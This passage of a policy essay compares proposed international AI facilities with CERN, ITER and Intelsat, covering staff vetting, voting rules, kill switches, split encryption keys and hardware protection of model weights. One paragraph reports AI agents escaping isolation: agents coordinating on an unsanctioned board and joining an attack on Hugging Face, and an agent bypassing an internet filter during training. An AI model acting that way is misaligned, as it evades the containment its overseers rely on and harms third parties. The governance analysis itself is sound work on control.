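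CERN based its break with Russia on employers, not nationality, so Russian citizens who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. JINR also still participates under an agreement that runs until January 2030, though CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR* rules out new contracts for JINR scientists. Critics object that 93 per cent of JINR's employees are from Russia.

This was a humane way to end a scientific partnership, but an AI facility with secrets could copy very little of it. The break took 33 months from the invasion, whereas access to model weights might have to end within the hour. The facility could not let a departing student keep using them for another year. It also could not take back what people had learned. RIA Novosti's *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (February 2026) reported that the Russian Academy of Sciences was starting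 a programme to employ physicists returning from CERN. The academy's president expects them to help with large research machines in Russia. CERN loses little by this because it publishes its results anyway, but an AI facility could lose its training methods to a rival.

### ITER's staff and shared inventions

ITER combines direct employees with people seconded by its members, and its treaty forbids both groups to take instructions from governments. It has about a thousand staff, roughly two thirds of them from the European Union. The deal over where to build ITER entitled Japan to about a fifth of the posts, but it has usually filled fewer than one in twenty, apparently because too few of its engineers wanted to move to Provence.

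ITER's intellectual property rules treat what members bring to the project differently from what they create during it. If a member invents something while working on ITER, it keeps ownership but must give the other members and the organisation a free licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer the other members a licence on terms no worse than those it gives anyone else. Inventions by ITER's own staff, including seconded staff, belong to the organisation. Members have more freedom to protect trade secrets they had before the project.

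These rules work best for patents, which anyone can read but only licence holders can use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that leading AI laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets, and wants any agreement to cover jointly developed secrets as well as patents. Covering secrets is much harder. If ITER's rules applied to an AI facility, every member would receive the training methods for research, and nobody could easily tell whether a company in one of those countries was also using them to build a commercial model. Under MacAskill's more cautious draft treaty for Forethought, the organisation would own the models and other intellectual property, and passing the rights to a company would require a special majority.

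ITER has also kept working with Russia. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes nuclear fusion as the exception to Europe's break. Russia is a full member of ITER, so the other members have no short cooperation agreement they could let expire. The founders of an AI facility should assume that relations with a member may similarly collapse while its citizens are working inside.

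### MAGIC's rules

MAGIC's staff would work under rules closer to those of a nuclear weapons laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues want strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", which they do not define but compare to the way nuclear facilities monitor their scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Each team of scientists would know only its own part of the research. The facility would have patrols, cameras and biometric locks, and its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Employees who broke their non-disclosure agreements could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would keep staff out of similar AI projects after they left. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, adds security clearances and regular tests for vulnerabilities.

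Secrecy would extend to safety research. If MAGIC found a way to get the same performance from a smaller and more easily understood model, someone outside could apply the technique to the largest models and make them much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the facility to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from its own member states.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a large project can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and had about 130,000 workers at its peak. The project kept the bomb secret from the public, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to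 a copy. Hausenloy and colleagues also claim that CERN scientists need a "SECRET" clearance to work with classified information. They give no source, and CERN should have little such information because it has to publish its results.

The threat of prison works only if a court can try the offender. An international organisation has no criminal law of its own, and many countries refuse to extradite their citizens, so the host country might be unable to prosecute a researcher who took a method home. The Euratom treaty of 1957 handles this well by requiring each member state to treat a leak of Euratom's secrets as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and to prosecute an offender within its jurisdiction if another member asks.

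The ban on similar work after leaving would do little unless MAGIC's monopoly broke down, because until then nobody else could legally do such work. In a plan without a monopoly, a permanent ban would badly hurt recruitment, since a researcher who disliked the job could never return to the industry. California, where many of the leading companies are based, refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses anyway. Paid leave for six months or a year would be fairer, and might protect most methods for as long as they stayed valuable.

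Background checks on staff cannot stop an AI system in training from reaching the internet, so the facility's isolation must also hold against the system itself. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during a cyber test, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

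Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may make MAGIC less secure. They would open the worldwide ban to many countries but limit the most advanced research to a few people. MAGIC would select those people based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries without access to the research to join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety.

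This may work for countries that have no prospect of building advanced AI, but China would find it much harder to accept. If most of the people who passed the checks were Americans and citizens of allied states, the Chinese government could reasonably suspect that the ban existed to stop its research. It is also unclear who would do the checking. A candidate's bank records, criminal record and former colleagues are mostly in their own country, whose government could hide a connection to its intelligence service. MAGIC could ask several governments for information, but its records would be least reliable for candidates from the countries that most distrusted each other.

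### Starting with allies, or calling researchers home

The nine countries that would found MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI already share secrets. Five are the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which have shared intelligence since the early Cold War, and Forethought gives these arrangements as a reason for choosing them. The other four also have agreements with the United States on protecting classified information.

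The plan still has no rules for vetting staff, and its membership could grow far beyond the founders. The plan encourages China to join as a non-founding member, and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy non-voting stakes. MacAskill wants the project to withstand cyberattacks by states, and he recognises that more participants could make information security harder. The draft treaty does not specify whether China, as a member, could send researchers or would only receive profits and votes.

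Contracting the work to AI companies would provide experienced staff, but some would come from outside the founding states. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A rule that admitted only citizens of the nine founding states would exclude many of these researchers. American export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that person's country, so a German engineer might need a licence to see work done by the project's contractor in Texas.

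MacAskill expects an international project to recruit researchers more easily. Leading American researchers may be reluctant to work for their government alone, and he thinks they would accept burdensome security more readily if several democracies shared control. This seems plausible for researchers who fear a concentration of power, though others may care more about pay or the freedom to publish.

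The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative relies much more on such motives. Its blueprint proposes that bridge powers "call home" leading researchers by offering good salaries, frontier-scale computing and work in the public interest. It argues that many researchers are unhappy with opaque corporate development, and that a commitment to transparency, safety and democratic legitimacy would attract them.

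As evidence, the blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from countries other than the United States and China or currently work in them. The figure is based on Google Scholar's list of researchers tagged "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. Either condition is enough, so the count would include a French scientist who had spent twenty years in California as well as an American teaching in Toronto.

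That is good evidence that AI research is international, but weak evidence that bridge powers could recruit most of the 87. The blueprint does not separate those who already work in such countries from those who would have to move. It counts people from all third countries, including some that might never join the partnership. Citations also build up over a career, so the list favours senior scientists over the younger engineers who do much of the training of current models. Some of the 87 would probably come, and a few famous names would help attract others. But the partnership would have to compete for them with companies such as Meta, which reportedly offered one Apple researcher more than $200 million in 2025.

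The promise of openness also needs to be more specific. The blueprint leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, and it calls for protecting industrial secrets. A researcher who joined to publish could feel misled if the partnership kept its methods secret. The partnership could honestly promise open governance and published safety results, but before candidates move, it should tell them which parts of their work they could never discuss. Stanford HAI would settle at least the principles of research security in the founding agreement of its proposed institute.

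### What would be left of CERN's model

A secret facility could keep much of CERN's administration, with members pooling their money, buying equipment together and hiring staff who owe no obedience to their home governments. But governments normally issue security clearances, and a government could pressure employees by threatening to withdraw theirs. The facility should therefore have its own vetting office, which would ask members for information but make the final decision, and a fair way to hear appeals. Staff at CERN and ITER can take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, but its judges would need permission to examine secret evidence if they were to hear the facility's cases.

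The treaty could keep the ban on military work, but outsiders would find it harder to check. Anyone can read CERN's results, but if a facility were secret, other states would have to trust inspectors or the staff.

CERN's system of visitors would be disrupted most, because no security office could closely supervise 12,000 people with employers all over the world. Many of them could still test finished models remotely through an application programming interface (API), sending questions and receiving answers without seeing the weights. The facility could publish safety findings and test results after a review, but not methods that would help others train a model. These limits on publishing would be hardest on young scientists, who need published work to earn a doctorate and find their next job. The European Future AI Initiative can avoid most of these losses as long as it keeps to open science.

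### What four people could see

None of the proposals specifies in detail what particular people could see. The limits in the table are inferences from MAGIC's compartments, Ho and colleagues' discussion of model access, and practice at CERN, ITER and nuclear sites.

| Person | Would need | Could do without | Could still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member state's inspector | Chip inventory, records of training runs, safety-test results | Weights and training code | Size and timing of runs |
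| Seconded researcher | API access; for some work, the weights of an older model | The newest weights and other teams' methods | Methods learned on the job |
| Contractor's engineer | Physical access to faulty equipment | Any login to the model | Hardware layout, or data on a stolen part |
| Host-state official | Power, cooling, fire and building-safety systems | Computer screens and data | Power use, and so when a large run starts |

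An inspector has to be able to detect an unauthorised training run. To do this, the inspector could compare the number of chips and their power use with the facility's records, and watch staff run safety tests. Neither requires a copy of the weights. But an inspector who works for a member state is supposed to report to its government, so the facility has to assume that government will learn everything the inspector learns.

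Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. Britain and Norway built a prototype device that measured radiation from a sealed container and showed only whether the contents passed the test, without revealing a warhead's design. Software could likewise compare a training run with the members' agreement and show the inspector only whether the run complied. Engineers would still have to convince every member that nobody had tampered with the software, which might mean showing them its code. An outside evaluator embedded at the facility would need more information, because checking a model's size is not enough to judge whether it is safe.

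Seconded researchers' access should depend on their research. Ho and colleagues think that people who design safety tests or look for harmful behaviour can do much of their work through an API. The facility could limit and record their questions to make it harder to train an imitation of the model on its answers. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights and design, but they may not need the latest and most sensitive model. They could study an older one on machines inside the facility.

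This would protect the newest weights reasonably well, but the researcher would still go home after a few years. The home government may have paid for the secondment partly so that its experts could learn to train advanced models. Fuchs is an extreme example of the danger, but an honest researcher could also pass on a method simply by using it in the next job. For the most sensitive teams, the facility should hire people directly and not accept secondments. Members would then get less training for their own experts, and some might want to pay less.

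A contractor's engineer needs no access to the model at all, but has to touch the machines that hold it. This would happen constantly. At the rate of chip faults that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 33 a day:

(148 ÷ 54) × (200,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 33

Two employees could escort each visiting engineer, and the facility could destroy broken disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer. The contract should set out these conditions. CERN (2025) already tells firms to take its access and working conditions into account when they bid for work on its site. Under MacAskill's plan, however, a contractor would develop the AGI, so some of the contractor's engineers would need access to the weights and the training code. The project would have to vet those engineers as strictly as its own staff.

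The nuclear industry has learned how much damage a subcontractor's employee can do. In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. He could get at these secrets even though his employer was several steps removed from the governments that owned them.

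The host-state official would have the narrowest access, at least if the host's authority covered only the building. A fire inspector could examine batteries, cooling pipes and emergency exits without seeing a screen. Access to Urenco's technology is also limited in this way. The operator of a French enrichment plant at Tricastin runs centrifuges based on it as sealed "black boxes", without access to their design.

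The host could still learn about training runs from the facility's electricity use. A large run uses so much power that the grid operator could often tell when it began, paused or ended. The facility could hide some of this by running other work between training runs, but that would use more electricity. During a fire, officials might also enter without an escort, and the facility should not try to keep them out. It should be able to shut down the machines so that a stolen disk would be useless without a decryption key kept elsewhere.

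## How members would decide, and how they could stop a training run

The members of a joint facility would have to agree in advance on who may order a training run to stop, and on rules for starting runs, choosing managers and releasing finished models. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes argue that such rules usually disappoint less because of politics than because it is intellectually hard to design a system that lets a group decide efficiently and still protects each member's legitimate interests. CERN, ITER and Intelsat each made this trade-off differently.

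### One vote per state at CERN

Each member of CERN has one vote in its council, so Germany has one of the 25 votes even though it pays about a fifth of the budget. Under Article V of CERN's convention, most decisions require a simple majority of the members voting, and the budget requires two thirds of those voting. Approving a new programme, or appointing or dismissing the director-general, requires two thirds of all members, which is now 17 states. Admitting a new member requires the approval of every existing member.

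CERN softens this equality by dividing its work into programmes. A member must join at least one basic programme but can stay out of others, and it doesn't pay for those or generally vote on them. The most important decisions about a programme need the support of two thirds of its participants and two thirds of all members. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote unless the council excuses it.

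Under CERN's rules, a member that declines to pay for an experiment normally has no vote on it. This suits accelerators, because a country that stays out of an experiment has little to lose from it. But a member that declined to pay for an AI training run would still share the danger if the run produced a dangerous model. An AI facility could let members opt out of paying for a run, but they should keep their votes on its safety.

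CERN's council has to meet only once a year, so the director-general makes many important decisions. In 2000, physicists at LEP, then CERN's largest collider, saw what looked like the first signs of the Higgs boson and asked to run the machine for another year. The scientific committees could not agree. The director-general, Luciano Maiani, closed LEP that November so that builders could install the Large Hadron Collider in its tunnel. The signs turned out to be misleading, since the Higgs boson was too heavy for LEP to produce. CERN could safely leave this decision to one person because the worst result of a mistake would have been a missed discovery.

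### Unanimity and weighted votes at ITER

ITER's council meets twice a year. According to the treaty text in the Official Journal of the European Union, it must agree unanimously to appoint a director-general, set the total budget, change the cost sharing, admit a member or recommend treaty amendments. On other matters, the members try to reach consensus and vote only if that fails.

The votes then reflect the members' contributions. If they matched construction contributions exactly, the European Union would have about 45 per cent and need only one other member for a majority. The treaty leaves the exact distribution and the required majorities to the council's rules of procedure. As the host party, the European Union must also agree to any decision on safety and licensing.

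ITER's unanimity rule prevents the other members from doubling the contribution of a country that pays 9 per cent. It also lets any of the seven members veto a higher total budget when the project runs late, as it has for most of its history. After an outside assessment in 2013 criticised the project's slow decision-making, the council appointed Bernard Bigot as director-general in 2015 and gave him more authority.

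### Intelsat and Comsat

The Intelsat treaty (FCDO, 1966) put an Interim Communications Satellite Committee in charge of designing, building and operating the satellites. A participant needed a share of at least 1.5 per cent for a seat, but small participants could pool their shares to get one.

Shares depended on expected use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founders counted domestic telephone calls over more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones. This helped the United States, which had long-distance traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 per cent. The more common figure of 61 per cent fits the rules better. New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to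 make room for them:

61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

Starting from 60.1 per cent, the same calculation gives 49.9 per cent, which would have cost the United States its majority.

That majority was enough for ordinary decisions. For fourteen important ones, the United States also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

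The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), an American company that Congress had provided for in 1962, managed the system. COMSAT (1978) dates the company's formation to 1 February 1963 and describes it as privately owned, with a mandate to set up a global satellite system together with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half the shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors. Comsat also cast the American votes, which were a majority, on the committee that supervised it. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

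The permanent treaty of 1973 corrected this by transferring management to Intelsat itself, with a transition period until 1979. In the treaty text provided by the Japanese space agency JAXA, each governor's votes depend on how much the countries they represent use the satellites for public telecommunications. The treaty also capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of use.

On the new board, an important decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they had. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three allies to block the second. Its share later fell to about a quarter.

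The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this in return for a quick agreement. It cared most about early decisions, such as what type of satellite to build, and was willing to share power later. Forethought suggests that it might accept a similar bargain on AGI, unless it expects its lead to grow. The bargain would be worse for its allies this time. A country that waited nine years for a fairer share of Intelsat still got a useful satellite network, but the most important decisions about AGI may come in the first few months.

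| Institution | Distribution of votes | Ordinary decisions | Important decisions | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One per state | Simple majority | Two thirds of all members, or unanimity | Director-general |
| ITER | By contribution | Consensus, otherwise weighted vote | Unanimity | Director-general |
| Intelsat, 1964 | By expected use; US at least 50.5% | Majority of votes | US votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Comsat |
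| Intelsat, 1973 | By use; US at most 40% | Majority of governors, on procedure only | Four governors with two thirds of votes, or all governors but three | Comsat at first, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Intelsat for AGI | By equity; US 52% | Majority of votes | Two thirds of votes; in one version, also six of nine founders | One or more AI companies under contract |

### Equity and votes in Intelsat for AGI

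MacAskill's plan follows the Intelsat of 1964 more closely than the Intelsat of 1973. Forethought describes the plan's central idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. This should make the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable to Washington.

The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, which would have to stop training their own frontier models. Half of this would be divided equally among them and half according to population. The project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to other states, companies and individuals to help pay for successive training runs. Votes would be allocated according to equity, but only states could vote.

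A simple majority is enough for most matters. Forethought's draft treaty lists nine major decisions that need more:

- which company or companies will develop AGI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property rights to private companies
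- when to release a model's weights
- whether to turn away a willing new member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The list does not include starting or stopping a training run, so both would be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone with its 52 per cent. The other founders could vote on whether to deploy a model but not on whether to create it. Yet some of the dangers that worry MacAskill, such as theft of the weights or an American takeover, could arise before anyone deploys the model.

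The draft might fill this gap by requiring AI development to follow a responsible scaling policy, which members would adopt by a supermajority. Such a policy sets out the safeguards developers must have in place before a model reaches each new level of ability. Members could use it to require a pause whenever a model failed certain tests. But somebody would have to judge whether the model had failed, and that would again be an ordinary decision unless the policy assigned it to an independent body. The draft also does not specify whether training could begin before members had agreed on a policy.

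### Testing the two-thirds rule

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, but the proposal never defines which votes count towards the total. If all the equity counts, the founders can only just reach two thirds together:

52% + 15% = 67%

They would pass the threshold by a third of a percentage point. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent equally, each would have 1.875 per cent, so any one of them could block a major decision unless states outside the group voted for it.

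But if the total leaves out equity that nobody can vote with, the United States could have two thirds on its own. This would happen if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, or if the project had not yet sold it.

| Votes in the total | Size of the total | US share | Does the US have two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
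| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

In the second case, the United States would need no one's support until other states had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points. The project would probably start this way, since MacAskill wants to sell the equity gradually. The allies would therefore have the least influence at the beginning, when they would be choosing the company and agreeing on the model spec.

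It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and many of these countries would not be members. The main proposal limits the board to states with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and equity that a country receives for free is not an investment. It would be too small anyway. If every country qualified, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get the largest share:

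(5% × 0.18) + (5% ÷ 190) ≈ 0.9%

The 1964 agreement let small participants pool their shares for a seat, but MacAskill's plan has no such rule.

As a second safeguard, the main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders even if it had enough votes alone. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this safeguard and requires only two thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight in a work-in-progress note, but it is a serious one. If the voting total left out the 23 per cent, the United States could make every major decision by itself under the draft treaty.

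The founders' condition would still be useful if states bought the remaining equity. If China joined and bought all 23 per cent, it and the United States would together have 75 per cent of the votes. Without the condition, they could change the model spec even if every other founder objected.

In 1964, Intelsat's negotiators avoided having to define the total vote by specifying how many votes the United States needed beyond its own. A treaty for AGI could similarly require the support of the United States and at least five other founders, so nobody would have to decide how to count unsold shares.

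Posner and Sykes discuss a more radical solution, quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs one unit and ten cost 100. A small founding member that strongly objected to one model could spend most of its budget on that decision, while the United States would find it expensive to dominate every decision. Posner and Sykes accept that quadratic voting may be too new and unusual for governments to adopt, and it would be a particularly bold choice for an AGI project.

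None of these changes would let the other members stop the United States. They could refuse to approve a major decision, but even with all the remaining 48 per cent, they could not win a vote to halt a run. MacAskill therefore also relies on technical safeguards.

### Who could use the kill switch

Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to the kill switches, which are meant to deter an American takeover. The proposal does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone or all nine would have to act together.

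If all nine had to agree, the switches would be useless for this purpose, because the United States would have to consent to its own punishment. If one was enough, the deterrent would be strong, but the project could stop because of a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel. Suppose that each founder had a 2 per cent chance each year of using the switch without good reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is:

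1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 17%

The harm from a mistaken shutdown depends on what the switch does. If it only cuts the power, the project loses little work. If it destroys the chips, a mistake could cost tens of billions of dollars. The founders could reasonably let any one member pause a run for a few days, but require several members to act together to do permanent damage.

*An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of Forethought's plan, concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept kill switches. It offers a milder version that Lukas Finnveden suggested, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share at any time if it thought that others were breaking the agreement.

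This version is easier to operate because no founder needs another's permission, but the footnote does not give the fraction of the chips each founder would own. If they owned chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would have 52 of every 67, or about 78 per cent, and the others could destroy only the remaining 22 per cent. A run that would have taken 90 days on all the chips would then take the United States about 116 days, which would hardly deter a government that expected to control AGI at the end. To cause a much longer delay, the other founders would need a far larger share of the chips than of the equity. If they owned half the chips, the same run would take 180 days.

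Any shutdown switch at an American site would also have to work even if American soldiers seized the building. They could cut the cable carrying the stop order, or route power around the switch. A better design would have the chips stop unless they regularly received signed permission to continue, so that cutting the cable would shut them down.

Nvidia, the largest AI chip maker, has opposed such features. When Chinese regulators summoned it in the summer of 2025 over alleged backdoors in chips it sold in China, Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong argument against hidden switches in chips for the general market, but a weaker one when the customer asks for the switch and knows who controls it. The project would still have to persuade Nvidia or another company to build one.

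### How a split key works

MacAskill also wants to encrypt the model's weights so that nobody can read them unless two thirds of the founders agree. The newsletter edition names Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, as one way to do this.

For example, three people could share the number 7 as a secret that any two of them can recover. Someone draws a straight line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) respectively. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the secret at x = 0. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0.

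For a six-of-nine key, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The key is s. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points determine the curve, and therefore the key. With only five points, every possible key remains equally likely, if the computer uses a suitable form of arithmetic. More computing power would not help five founders, because they do not have enough information.

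The founders would split the encryption key rather than the weights, because each share has to be as long as the secret being split. Splitting a model of 16 trillion bits would create nine files of that size, whereas a typical encryption key has only 256 bits.

Under MacAskill's rule, any six of the nine founders could unlock the model, so six allies could do it without the United States, which would have paid for most of it. MacAskill does not discuss this possibility, and Washington would probably object to it. A simple solution is to encrypt the weights twice, with one key held by the United States and a second that any five of the other eight founders could recover together. Unlocking the model would then require the United States and five other founders, as major decisions do in the main proposal.

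If one engineer generated the keys, that engineer could keep a copy. Cryptographers have methods that let the holders create a shared key together without anyone ever seeing the whole key, and the founders should insist on one of these.

A more serious limitation is that the software must decrypt a model's weights before the chips can run it. During training the weights change at every step, and the chips hold a current copy throughout. A split key can protect backups and finished models in storage, but if a host seized the data centre during a run, the weights would already be in the machines, unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

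### Protecting a model while it runs

The founders would therefore have to rely on the hardware at the site. The most relevant technology is confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the computer's owner cannot normally read. The processor also produces a signed certificate identifying the software it is running. The founders could release their shares of the key only to machines with a valid certificate for software that every founder had approved. The machines would lose the key when the power went off.

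This hardware improved considerably in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia had introduced confidential computing to its AI chips with the H100. Its next generation, Blackwell, extended the encryption to the links between chips, which matters because a frontier model is too large for one chip. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Vera Rubin, a system designed to protect a whole rack of 72 graphics processors together.

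However, manufacturers design these protections mainly to stop hackers and dishonest administrators, not a government that controls the building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. With these keys they could forge certificates and undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not intend their products to prevent such physical attacks. A government that had seized a data centre and had its own national laboratories could mount much stronger attacks than these researchers did.

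The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives physical access as a reason to avoid foreign computing providers, who could use it to read data or manipulate a model. It adds that better hardware security might change its assessment. TEE.fail suggests that hardware security is not yet good enough for a government to trust a rival with the site.

Ordinary security may not solve the problem either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing model weights without a government's help. For the half of MacAskill's project in the United States, the obvious government to ask is the American one, which the split key is also supposed to restrain.

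Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies, so that a host's soldiers could not use them without a code from the United States. American guards also stayed with the weapons, so the locks only had to hold until Washington could respond. The smaller founders of an AI project could post their own staff inside the American sites and keep the keys in cases that would erase them if opened. These measures might delay a takeover by days or weeks. The delay would help if the other founders had a response ready, such as cutting off chip supplies, but a stolen AGI could become useful much faster than a stolen warhead.

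### Pausing a run and releasing a model

MAGIC would have the strictest rule for continuing development. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to first build "provably safe" models that are as capable as existing ones, then slowly move on to stronger systems. If it could not prove that a model was safe, it would stop building until there was new evidence or a scientific breakthrough. They also want someone to be able to abort a run, but they do not propose a council or voting rule, define what would count as proof, or say who would judge it.

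The default, meaning what happens when a vote falls short, is important, perhaps more so than the size of the majority required. Suppose 60 per cent of a council's votes favour pausing a run. If a pause needs two thirds, the run continues. If continuing needs two thirds, the run stops, even if only 40 per cent want a pause. The same two-thirds rule can therefore protect either speed or caution. Intelsat for AGI would let the United States choose between them, while MAGIC would set caution as the default in advance.

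This choice is workable for MAGIC as long as its monopoly holds. The plan's weakness is that it has no agreed test, so members that disliked the project could keep asking for more evidence, and the world's only advanced AI laboratory might never train anything new. Some supporters of a pause would be happy with that result, but governments that had joined for medical breakthroughs and economic growth would not.

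Timing is a problem for all the plans. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two meetings of CERN's or ITER's council. Intelsat's members had to wait 60 days before their lower threshold applied, which is two thirds of such a run. Someone on duty at the site therefore needs the power to stop a run immediately. The council could then decide whether to resume, and could require two thirds of the votes to do so. A delay of a few days is justified when there is a serious warning to check.

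The person with this power should not work for the company that is training the model. Comsat caused resentment by both managing the satellite system and holding a majority of the votes, and an AI contractor would have a stronger interest than Comsat did in finishing its work. The contractor would also understand the model better than the governments supervising it. MacAskill makes the choice of contractor a major decision. If replacing the contractor is also a major decision, the United States could keep an American company as contractor against the wishes of all the other members.

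The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint is closer to CERN's arrangement. Member states would oversee the partnership, but its appointed leaders would have "operational autonomy" to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed some earlier projects. This is sensible for a group trying to catch up with American companies, but the blueprint has no voting rule and does not specify when governments could overrule the leaders or halt a training run. A director with wide powers and a mandate to be competitive would have little reason to halt a run.

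The blueprint, which lets the founders decide whether to release models, argues that a partnership is less likely than a single country to keep technology to itself, because its members have different interests and some will press for access. It counts this as an advantage, which is probably right when a model is safe, but the same pressure would make a dangerous model harder to hold back.

The rules for releasing a model should depend on whether members can reverse the release. The facility can close an API when problems appear, but it cannot recover weights once it has published them. MacAskill's proposal requires the same majority for both kinds of release. A safer rule would set a higher threshold for publishing weights and let a few founders suspend an API while the council considers the evidence. Withdrawing a model is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could do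 it quickly on its own, but the other founders could not.

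## What happens to AI development outside the facility

The plans differ most on whether companies could keep training leading models once a joint facility opened. MAGIC would make this illegal everywhere else. The Oxford blueprint and the Centre for Future Generations' European plan would impose no ban, so their facilities would have to compete with OpenAI, Google and other companies. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI and Belfield's Allied Public-Private Partnership fall in between. Both might end up with nearly all frontier training, MacAskill's through a treaty and Belfield's by controlling who can buy the best chips.

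### What the exclusive plans would forbid

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two limits on training compute. National regulators would monitor and audit any training run above the lower limit, and only MAGIC could carry out runs above the higher limit, set at 10^24 FLOP. Development of narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection could continue.

MacAskill's plan for Forethought is less consistent. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. In the draft treaty, they may train above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves the run and can verify that the new model will not be able to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Google would have to stop frontier training under the summary but could apply for a licence under the draft. Approving a run would be an ordinary decision, so the United States could apparently license its own companies without its partners'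 support. Inspectors would also struggle to apply the automation test, because any model that programs well is useful for AI research.

Belfield explicitly rejects a ban. If his partnership's pilot went well, manufacturers would sell the partnership the newest chips first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership. It would later pass its older chips to licensed companies, which could use them to train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. For a company at the frontier, this would be close to a ban phased in with each chip generation. It wouldn't affect the chips companies already own, which could keep them competitive for a year or two.

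### What the limits would catch

The table compares both limits with some well-known models. Epoch AI estimated the totals for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4, and Meta published the total for Llama. The other two are calculated from the developers' own figures.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Above 10^24? | Above 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
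| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
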